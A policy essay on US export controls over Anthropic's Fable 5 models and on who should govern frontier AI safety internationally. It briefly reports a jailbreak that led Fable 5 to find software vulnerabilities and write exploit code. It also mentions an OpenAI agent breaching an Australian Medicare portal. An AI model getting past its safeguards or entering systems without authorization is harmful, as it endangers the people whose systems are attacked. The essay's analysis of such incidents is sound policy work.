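The rule suits blueprints and source code better than a closed model, whose customers receive answers but never see the weights. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. It also points out that foreigners can reach a model indirectly. For example, if a German programmer at a Chicago bank uses a coding tool that passes her requests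 to Fable 5 in the background, the bank could be exporting to Germany even though she is in Illinois.

Anthropic's statement did not name the legal instrument. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), an unofficial guide for businesses, identifies it as an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. If the guide is right, the department could act within a day, without publishing a rule or asking for comments.

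Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their foreign staff can reach restricted models and through which tools. In June, Americans lost access too, which gave Anthropic's domestic customers a reason to want the order lifted. Once this kind of preparation lets companies sort their users by nationality, a future order could affect only foreigners, and it might then last longer.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

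According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, so this account of the government's reasoning relies partly on the company it restricted. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and feared that hostile actors could do the same. Bove reports that when the controls ended, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

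Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing special, since every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company argued that holding the whole industry to this standard would stop practically all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

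Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran the comparison itself, although the government knew of the Amazon report and could have repeated the test. The government's caution was still defensible. Anthropic thought that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most of what the safeguards block. The company also says the model behind Fable 5's safeguards is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. An official who hears of one bypass and can't yet tell how far it goes has good reason to stop the model first and investigate afterwards.

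But that is an argument for stopping everyone, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Restricting access by nationality makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services, though these could presumably use an American's account. The government may have used export law because it was the quickest tool available.

Anthropic resolved the dispute by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless programming requests than before. This affects programmers outside the United States too, although Anthropic settled the matter with US officials.

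A week later, Singapore's government had to answer questions about its own access from Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament. He asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier AI and how the government would secure it against further US restrictions. If the government thought Singapore could do without access, he asked how far behind the frontier the country could acceptably be. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) began its July 7 answer by calling access "helpful for specific use cases, such as advanced research". This was a mild opening, given that Singapore's financial regulator had called in the heads of major financial institutions over the threat from Mythos.

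Britain had a stronger case for an exception than most countries, because its AI safety institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. But Anthropic describes the order as covering every foreign national, which, read literally, included the British testers.

### Access as a chokepoint

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for what happens when a state with legal authority over the hub of a network, such as the system banks use to send each other payment messages, uses it against those who depend on it. The state can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

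Closed frontier models fit this description well. Customers around the world send their requests to a few American companies, and in June a US government order stopped the service within hours. The government's opportunity to monitor users is less obvious. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and after the order it promised to notify the government quickly of significant misuse. A foreign ministry has no good way to verify that American officials don't read its requests, though neither practice means that they do.

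Companies have already denied access to other technologies. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. In 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. The Planet Labs case is closer to what Farrell and Newman had in mind, because a government asked for the restriction.

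The June order was barely an attempt to coerce other countries. The directive, as Anthropic describes it, contained no demand on foreign governments, and Anthropic and Washington reached the settlement that ended it. A better example of coercion comes from ECFR, which writes that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Still, foreign governments now know that Washington can withdraw a model overnight, and it could attach conditions to a later withdrawal.

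### The frontier premium and Carnegie's four scenarios

The harm from losing access to a frontier model depends on what else is available. Winter-Levy and his colleagues use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. They combine this premium with the speed of progress at the frontier to get four scenarios for middle powers.

In the Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. The leading laboratories also learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the ability and incentive to ration the best models. Its allies may lobby for privileged access, especially for government agencies, while the public gets little.

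The names of the other three scenarios suggest where they belong. Tiered Access fits slow progress with a large premium. The United States could still favor some countries over others, but those left out would have more time to negotiate or find substitutes. Transform or Die fits fast progress with a small premium. Nearly everyone could get powerful models, so a country would worry less about access than about keeping up with competitors and attackers. Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress with a small premium. Losing access would do little harm, and the countries that used AI well would gain most. Winter-Levy and his colleagues caution that the two variables are not fully independent, since heavy spending on computing power may both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The world may also move from one scenario to another.

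They see the beginnings of Chokepoint World in the June restrictions. That fairly describes how the government acted, but the size of the premium is harder to judge. It was apparently zero for the behavior that prompted the order, since Kimi K2.7 could do the same, but large for the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, at least by Anthropic's account. A country can therefore be in two scenarios at once. Losing access may barely affect its tax office, which needs letters translated and forms checked, but leave its cyber agency badly exposed.

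### Do open-weight models remove the dependence?

If open models stay competitive, the stakes of the frontier race could fall for many countries, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. No one can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded, though it may perform worse than the one it replaces. China's best models, most of them open, are about six months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The tax office would lose little by using a model that far behind.

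In cyber defense, restricting Mythos keeps it away from most criminals, which may protect defenders who only have a six-month-old model until an open model reaches the same level. 80,000 Hours expects that within months. Attackers and defenders everywhere will then get the new ability on the same day, but Glasswing partners will already have spent months repairing their software, while countries outside the program will not have had that time.

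The open models that some countries count on as an alternative also depend on American technology. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help, especially chips. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that US officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Beijing rejects the charge. If the accusation is true and American laboratories find a way to stop the distillation, the premium will grow.

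Cost could keep countries dependent even if the premium disappeared. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, imagines a "Brent Crude AI" market, in which models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil but only very large companies can afford to produce them. A country could then change suppliers easily but still be unable to produce its own models. Open-weight models suit ordinary office work if a country has the chips to run them, but they are a poor choice for the few tasks where using a model months behind the frontier is dangerous.

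### What the threat of withdrawal does to cooperation

The threat could make implementing countries more compliant, but a government can only comply if it knows what would satisfy Washington, and the June order left that unclear. Britain had helped with safety testing, and other countries had organizations in Glasswing that had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but none of this protected them. A government could reasonably conclude that cooperating on safety does not secure access.

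The US has since made a clearer demand, though it concerns loyalty more than safety. The State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, along with 28 other countries. "Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. Kazakhstan has its own reasons to hedge, including Chinese investment and a data center deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion, so its choice can't be attributed to the June order.

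Some advisers want countries to move closer to the American companies. Forethought, a research group, suggests that countries host secure data centers in return for guaranteed access, and use frontier AI so widely that cutting them off becomes expensive for the company. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that such a bargain would deepen Europe's capture by American firms. The June case partly supports her view. Anthropic said the order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company wanted to restore access immediately, but the controls lasted 18 days. Heavy use gives a country an ally in the company, but the company did not make the decision in June.

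Users who lose access to American models can most easily switch to Chinese ones. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, an opinion article, recommends that middle powers jointly threaten to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricts access. The threat would be credible for uses where American models offer only a small advantage, but much less so for cyber defense. The June order was probably too short to make many customers switch, especially since Anthropic's older models remained online, but repeated orders could. Even if those orders were meant to keep a dangerous model under control, the switch might reduce safety, because an American developer can't monitor a Chinese model running on a ministry's own computers or add a classifier to it after someone finds a jailbreak.

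According to ECFR, countries would have the most secure access if they built their own models, but the cost is likely prohibitive for any one of them. Leicht estimated in an interview with Reed that even a group of allied democracies would need something like $500 billion over four years. Until their own models were ready, these countries would still depend on American or Chinese ones. On the cyber threat, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) draws the more modest lesson from earlier crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

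For now, foreign governments therefore seem most likely to hedge, using American models where they are much better and open models where the difference is small. This is a sensible way to protect supply, but it does not rebuild trust in American safety claims. The next time Washington restricts a model on safety grounds, foreign governments will have to judge whether safety is the real reason. Lutnick's phrase about "alignment" with US interests makes this harder, because it could mean either safety or obedience.

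An agreed measure of danger would help, and Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. With such a scale, officials in Singapore or London could check whether an order was proportionate to the danger, but only if they could see the evidence. So far Anthropic has promised early access and rapid warnings to the US government.

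## Whether every affected country should have a say

Being affected by a decision doesn't by itself give people a right to take part in it. Someone who paints her house orange affects the whole street, but she doesn't have to give her neighbors a vote. Similarly, Australians had no part in the decisions that let an OpenAI agent reach a Medicare website, and foreign customers had no part in the order that cut them off from Fable 5, but this alone doesn't show that they should have.

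There are two arguments that frontier AI is different. The first is that it is unfair to expose people to a serious danger without giving them a say in it. The second is that safety rules will not work unless most countries help to make and enforce them. The opposing view is that the United States and China, which host every company at the frontier, can settle the matter between themselves. Here, a country has "a say" if its objections can change a decision, even if it can't block one.

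### The argument from fairness

1. People whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Decisions about the safety of frontier models affect people in every country.
3. People in every country should therefore have a say in those decisions.

The idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is known as the all-affected-interests principle. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that a group cannot vote on who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. Countries usually avoid this problem by counting as members the people who live inside their borders or hold their passports. Goodin argued that borders are a rough stand-in for shared interests. If so, they are a poor guide when a decision made in one country affects people in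 another.

It is hard to determine who is affected by a decision before it is made. Suppose that only people affected by the actual outcome may take part. If a company withholds a dangerous model, hardly anyone abroad is affected, so hardly anyone abroad had a right to be consulted. If it releases the model and criminals use it against hospitals in Jakarta, Indonesians did have that right. This rule is circular, because the outcome determines who may take part but also depends on who does. Goodin avoided this problem by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and he accepted that this gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

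Peru should not get a vote on the price of a chatbot just because the price affects Peruvians, and many people would take that as a reason to drop the principle that every affected country should have a say. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, 2010) instead proposes giving each person a say in proportion to her stake. A company could then set its prices without consulting anyone abroad, but it could not decide alone how much risk of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable. This weaker principle is much easier to believe, though it makes the argument for giving other countries a say depend heavily on whether decisions about frontier AI put serious interests at stake.

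So far the damage abroad has been modest. Services Australia rated the vulnerability in its portal as low-impact, and the June controls lasted 18 days. But people abroad can have a stake in preventing harm that hasn't happened, just as people who live below a dam have a stake in its upkeep even in the years when it holds. This is one answer to a skeptic who says that the gravest dangers are guesses, and that guesses don't give anyone a right to interfere in a foreign company. The harder question is how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance near zero has little reason to treat frontier models differently from other imported software, and the argument from fairness gives that person no reason to change the estimate.

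Another objection is that a say is the wrong remedy, even when the stakes are high. An airline passenger is entitled to a safe plane but not to a role in designing it. Similarly, Australians may be entitled only to have American software stay out of their government's computers, and to compensation when it doesn't. Goodin himself considered compensation as an alternative to a vote.

For the Medicare breach this objection is quite strong, because nobody thinks the break-in was acceptable. Prompt notice and a duty to pay for the damage would have served Australians better than a vote on OpenAI's training plans. The objection is weaker where protecting some people disadvantages others, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of Singapore. Someone had to weigh the risk of misuse against the needs of local defenders, and some of the harm would have fallen on Singaporeans either way. The airline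 comparison also only partly supports the objection, because although passengers don't vote on wing design, nearly every government belongs to the UN body that sets international aviation standards.

Even if people everywhere deserve a say, governments hold the seats in international talks, and they may not speak for their people. The United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan both signed a September call for international controls on frontier AI. Neither is a democracy, and foreign workers make up most of the UAE's population. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2022) argues that good results are not enough to make AI governance legitimate, and that decisions must also be made in a way that meets at least a minimum standard of democracy. It concludes that much of existing global AI governance falls short. Adding more governments to the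 talks would not fix this if those governments don't answer to their own citizens.

Defenders of wide participation can reply that the present arrangement does worse on the same test. Kenyans can vote out their own government if it neglects AI safety, but they have no vote in American elections and no say in who runs OpenAI. Even an unelected government usually has some interest in keeping its hospitals and power stations running. This reply justifies including governments in the decisions for lack of a better option, but not treating a minister's signature as the consent of the people.

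The argument also has a practical gap, because a developer state that feels no duty to foreigners could accept every step above and still keep them out. Chesterman finds the same gap in the book he reviews, Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He complains that Maas often invokes what "we" should do about AI without explaining why the states and companies that hold the power would do it. The argument from effectiveness is meant to give developer states a selfish reason to let foreigners in.

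### The argument from effectiveness

1. Safety rules fail if dangerous models, their weights or their developers can move to states outside the rules.
2. Models, weights and developers can move.
3. States outside the rules will not enforce them unless they had a say in making them.
4. Rules that work therefore require wide participation.

The worry that work will move to places with looser rules has a long history in other fields. Chesterman expects technology companies to seek out permissive jurisdictions where they can, and he points out that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restrictions in 2001. Still, a rule with gaps can do a lot of good, as a speed limit saves lives although some drivers ignore it. How much the gaps matter depends on the harm. A few developers escaping the rules matters little if their carelessness can hurt only their own customers. But if one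 leaked model can help people anywhere build a biological weapon, a single escape could undo much of what the rules achieved elsewhere.

Frontier training runs are hard to move to another country because they need hundreds of thousands of chips, which a handful of American companies mostly own. A developer that disliked American law could not simply set up in a country such as Paraguay. Model weights are easier to move because they are files. Once a company publishes them or a thief copies them, they can be anywhere within hours. Most of China's best models are open and roughly six months behind the American ones, so a capability that only two or three companies control today may be available for download next year.

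Customers can also switch to another country's models. In The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist Alicia García Herrero looks at OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many models. American models' share of that traffic, measured in tokens, has fallen from around 70 percent to closer to 30 percent in a year. Price seems to explain most of the shift, since DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 costs $5. OpenRouter's users are more price-conscious than a bank or a ministry, but if safety rules made one country's models slower or more expensive, many customers could apparently leave within a year.

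The weakest part of the argument is the claim that outsiders need a say before they will cooperate, because a developer state can also use commercial pressure. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from reaching American chips through data centers in other countries. It did not need Brazil's agreement to impose the rule, which, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (a repost of another outlet's story), requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

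Pressure of this kind works best on goods that one country controls and can count, though even then some get through, as when Nvidia chips were smuggled into China. It works much less well on downloaded weights, or on tasks that need willing local officials, such as inspecting a data center, investigating a suspicious laboratory or reporting an incident promptly. Developers also need information that only other countries have, such as reports of safeguards failing more often in languages the company rarely tests. A government that sees the rules as someone else's is less likely to volunteer this help or information.

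The argument therefore supports participation by countries that could host, leak or detect something dangerous. Malaysia has a strong claim on these grounds because of its data centers. Malawi has hardly any claim, though its people would suffer as much as anyone in a pandemic. If fairness were the test, both would have a say, but a developer state that cares only about effectiveness would invite Malaysia and not Malawi.

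### The case for agreement among developer states alone

1. Only a few states can build frontier models.
2. Small groups agree faster than large ones.
3. Agreement among those few states is enough to keep frontier models safe.

The premise that only the United States and China develop frontier AI is fairly secure at present, but that may change. One large training run would bring France to the threshold for frontier models in Californian law, and states that never train a model from scratch can adapt open-weight models and remove their safeguards. A supporter of the two-state approach can answer that new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models. If Washington and Beijing handled those well, other countries would have several months to prepare before the same capabilities spread.

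A smaller group of countries seems likely to agree faster, because two governments form only one pair that could disagree, while twenty form 190. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, supports this point with the history of UN talks on cyber operations. A group of governmental experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. AI capabilities shift every few months, so a process that slow would fall far behind.

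The same history also gives some support to including all countries. The small expert group deadlocked in 2016–17. The UN General Assembly then set up a working group open to all members alongside a new expert group, and in 2021 both reaffirmed the 11 norms. This suggests that the number of countries mattered less than whether the main rivals wanted to agree, though it doesn't prove that large groups are quick, since reaffirming a text is easier than writing one.

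Rivals sometimes want to cooperate on safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists several motives, including risks that no one country can manage alone and the fear of escalating by accident. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Nobody consulted Brazil or Egypt, but sharing the designs made both countries safer.

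Bucknall and colleagues warn that when rival countries cooperate on AI safety research, the work can make models more capable as a side effect, help a rival catch up, or expose secrets. For example, testing whether a model can help build a chemical or nuclear weapon requires knowing how such weapons work. Bucknall and colleagues think that methods for verifying an agreement and shared protocols are safer places to start.

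That leaves the claim that agreement between the two would be enough. Whether it is true depends on what kind of good safety is.

### Best shots and weakest links

Economists call something a public good, such as clean air, if everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer showed that public goods differ in how individual contributions add up. He imagined a low-lying island where each owner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The wall is a weakest-link good because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, which therefore determines how safe the whole island is. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, for example, only one needs to hit.

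Scott Barrett applied the distinction to relations among states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One capable country could deflect an asteroid on behalf of everyone, but eradicating smallpox required every country to stop transmission, so rich countries had a strong reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. The last naturally occurring case was in 1977 in Somalia, one of the world's poorest countries. Barrett also discussed goods that depend on mutual restraint, where states are better off if all of them refrain from something.

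AI safety includes goods of each kind. A new method for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers would be a best-shot good if its inventor published it, because one laboratory could supply it to the whole world. Keeping a dangerous capability from criminals is closer to a weakest-link good, since they will get it from whoever guards it worst. A pause in training requires mutual restraint among developers, but a country without a developer would not have to do anything.

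The case for leaving decisions to the developer states is therefore strong for research and pauses, but weak for containing models that have already spread. Even a best-shot good can raise a question of fairness. For example, a country that deflects an asteroid away from its own territory might push it toward another country's, and the people there would reasonably want to be told about the plan.

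### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that two developers each have a 5 percent chance every year of causing a serious failure that crosses borders, and that the risks are independent. The chance that neither causes a failure in a given year is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90.2 percent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 9.8 percent. If an agreement cuts each developer's risk to 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure falls to about 2.0 percent.

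If there are ten developers and the agreement covers only two, the improvement nearly vanishes:

| Developers in the world | No agreement | Agreement covers two | Agreement covers all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 16.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 35.0% | 9.6% |

This isn't a pure weakest-link good, because every developer's carefulness counts, not only the least careful one's. The eight developers outside the agreement still account for most of the danger, and a single newcomer could also account for most of it if it were careless enough. With two developers inside the agreement at 1 percent each, one outsider with a yearly risk of about 8 percent would bring the total back to 9.8 percent, where it started. Strict rules in the two countries could erase the gain in this way if they drove a project to a place with lax rules.

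If ten companies were all in the United States and China, an agreement between the two governments could cover every one of them and cut the risk from 40.1 to 9.6 percent. Frontier training today is close to this case, so the bottom row does not describe the present. An agreement among twenty countries with no developers would leave the first column unchanged, although those countries could still limit the damage by repairing their systems. On these numbers, the two-state approach works well until serious developers appear elsewhere, or until open weights become dangerous enough that anyone who modifies them counts as a developer.

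The calculation also assumes that the agreement makes developers five times safer. Nothing in the agreement that the United States and China reached in September would obviously have that effect.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

According to Bucknall and colleagues, AI was first on the agenda of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023. Officials from the two countries held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI between their governments, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

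The White House announced the result on September 25, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange is due by November. The announcement contained no limits on training, no required tests and no capability thresholds.

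China's account matches on the main points but differs in emphasis. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports a commerce ministry statement that places the dialogue under the existing trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue, and the ministry says they have already held its first session. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders and a regular schedule. It also puts AI safety alongside tariffs and chips, which might tempt either side to make concessions on one issue in exchange for gains on another.

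The US and China don't agree on what to call the subject. The White House reported that both had agreed to use "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would only say it "respects the US side's wording". Their difference over global rules is more serious. When a reporter asked on September 28 whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So China does not publicly claim that a deal with the US would be enough.

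Trump doesn't want a larger framework or a very deep bilateral one. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council the same week that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's support for the UN is more welcoming to other countries, but China risks little by offering it while the US opposes the idea. China did not sign the September call for international controls either.

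García Herrero thinks neither side wants to slow down. China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a ceiling now would stop it just as its advantages begin to matter. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the September results may be near the most the relationship allows. If both are right, having only two parties makes an agreement easier to negotiate but doesn't make either of them want it more.

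### What has happened since

On October 23 China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, proposed that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", which he presented as a way to serve common security (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Such rules would also apply to countries that were not part of the discussions.

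Bessent described the American plans on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Those are the right subjects, but many of these groups are in third countries, whose police would have to stop them.

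A week after the speech, officials had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. The United States still has no general requirement for companies to report such incidents, so its officials could have a direct line to Beijing but not know about an incident that warranted an alert.

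Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The article also reported that the two sides had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session they had promised for November.

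The day after the meeting, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which concerned nuclear weapons. How far beyond depends on what counts as "major" and how much a person has to do to be "involved", and Bessent's description doesn't define either term. The promise also covers only how the two armed forces will behave and doesn't deal with how companies train, test or release their models.

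Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports the understanding alongside that week's tightening of chip controls. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing had just made it harder for Singapore, Malaysia and the other countries on the reported license list to buy chips, yet they had no part in the talks meant to manage that rivalry.

The dialogue was arranged quickly but has not yet produced anything that would make a model safer. That is a fair result for six months of diplomacy between rivals, and the UN cyber talks took far longer to reach their first norms. But the case for two-state agreement depends on a deal that changes how developers behave, and the dialogue is well short of that.

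Even a finished channel would probably not have helped Australia with the Medicare breach. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country, which would exclude an Australian website. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would not have met that standard even if it had happened in the United States. Under either standard, Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

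### What other countries said about being left out

Singapore came closest to an official complaint. On September 27, two days after the announcement, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. According to The Irish Times, he said that the global commons needed collective action "agreed through an inclusive process". The remarks quoted by the newspaper do not mention the US-China dialogue, so calling the speech a protest against it would go too far. Governments also had reasons to be tactful, since most of them trade heavily with both countries. The September call for controls, signed by leaders from 20 countries and the EU, was not a response to the dialogue because it came a few days earlier.

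Commentators were blunter. García Herrero wrote that the rest of the world, Europe included, was "not part of the conversation". Vashistha's Time essay, *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), objects that other countries have little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in India's The Tribune, accepts that a channel between the US and China may prevent miscalculation, but argues that it neither verifies what they do nor includes anyone else. The article says the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that without an agreed definition of an AI incident, nobody would know when to use an AI hotline.

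The complaint about exclusion is more justified for some parts of the dialogue than for others. Two nuclear powers can reasonably promise each other to keep humans in charge of their own weapons without inviting Singapore. They can also compare testing methods in private, and other countries would gain if American and Chinese models became safer as a result. But a warning helps only those who receive it. The two governments could agree to alert any country whose systems an AI agent has entered, with little downside for themselves beyond some embarrassment.

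Wang's "globally-applicable rules" would give outside countries the strongest claim to a say. If the United States and China set a capability threshold for the whole world, they would also be deciding how much risk people in Kenya or Indonesia must live with, and how long those people must wait for useful models. Even if both governments chose well, they would be choosing for several billion people who can't hold either of them accountable. They would also need many of those people's governments to enforce the threshold on model weights already stored on local computers.

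## Seats and influence in international forums

Most governments now take part in some international talks about AI, but taking part can give a country very little influence. A country has presence if its officials are in the room, voice if they can change a decision, and a veto if they can block one. Kenya was present at the first AI summit, in 2023, and signed its declaration. Showing that Kenya also had voice would require finding something in the declaration that would have been different without Kenya.

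Formal vetoes are rare in these forums because most of the texts are non-binding and a government that dislikes a text can refuse to sign it. A refusal has far more effect when it comes from a developer state. If the United States stayed out of an agreement on testing frontier models, for example, the agreement would not cover most of the models that matter. The two developer states therefore have something close to a veto, even where the rules don't give them one.

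| Forum | Who sits | Who drafts | Who can block | Does the result bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | The host, in talks with other governments | Nobody, though any government can refuse to sign | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | The country that holds the presidency | In practice any large member, since texts need consensus | No |
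| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The experts | No government | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 member states, with companies and civil society | Two co-chairs, in 2026 from El Salvador and Estonia | Nobody | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Any member | Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States | It can bind states, which would then have to bind their companies |
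| Council of Europe AI convention | The states that negotiated it | The same states | Nobody, though any state can stay out | Only through the laws of states that ratify it |

### Who was missing in 2024

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, reports that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of seven international AI initiatives, and seven states were party to all of them.

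The advisory body chose seven interregional initiatives outside the UN. Two were the AI principles that the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G20 each adopted in 2019. The other five were the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the first two AI summits. The body counted a country as taking part only if it had joined in its own right, not just through the EU or the African Union.

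The choice of initiatives affected the result. It left out regional work by the African Union and others, as well as UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, even though poor countries most reliably have seats in UN bodies. The advisory body was arguing for a larger UN role at the time, so the sample suited its case. The finding that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives means little, because one was a G7 statement that only the G7's seven members could have joined. Without that statement, nine countries would have been party to all of the remaining six.

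The figure of 118 is more reliable, since dropping the G7 statement would not change it. The missing countries included 48 of 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of 23 Eastern European countries was missing, and none of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe and its allies. The 118 included nine of the top 60 AI nations, according to the advisory body's slides, which are hosted on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency.

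Nobody appears to have repeated the count with the same method. The closest newer figure is for the New Delhi summit of February 2026. More than 90 countries signed its declaration, but only 75 had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least 15 or so of the 118 that had joined none must have signed in New Delhi. Including that declaration in the count would lower the 118 to roughly 100 or fewer.

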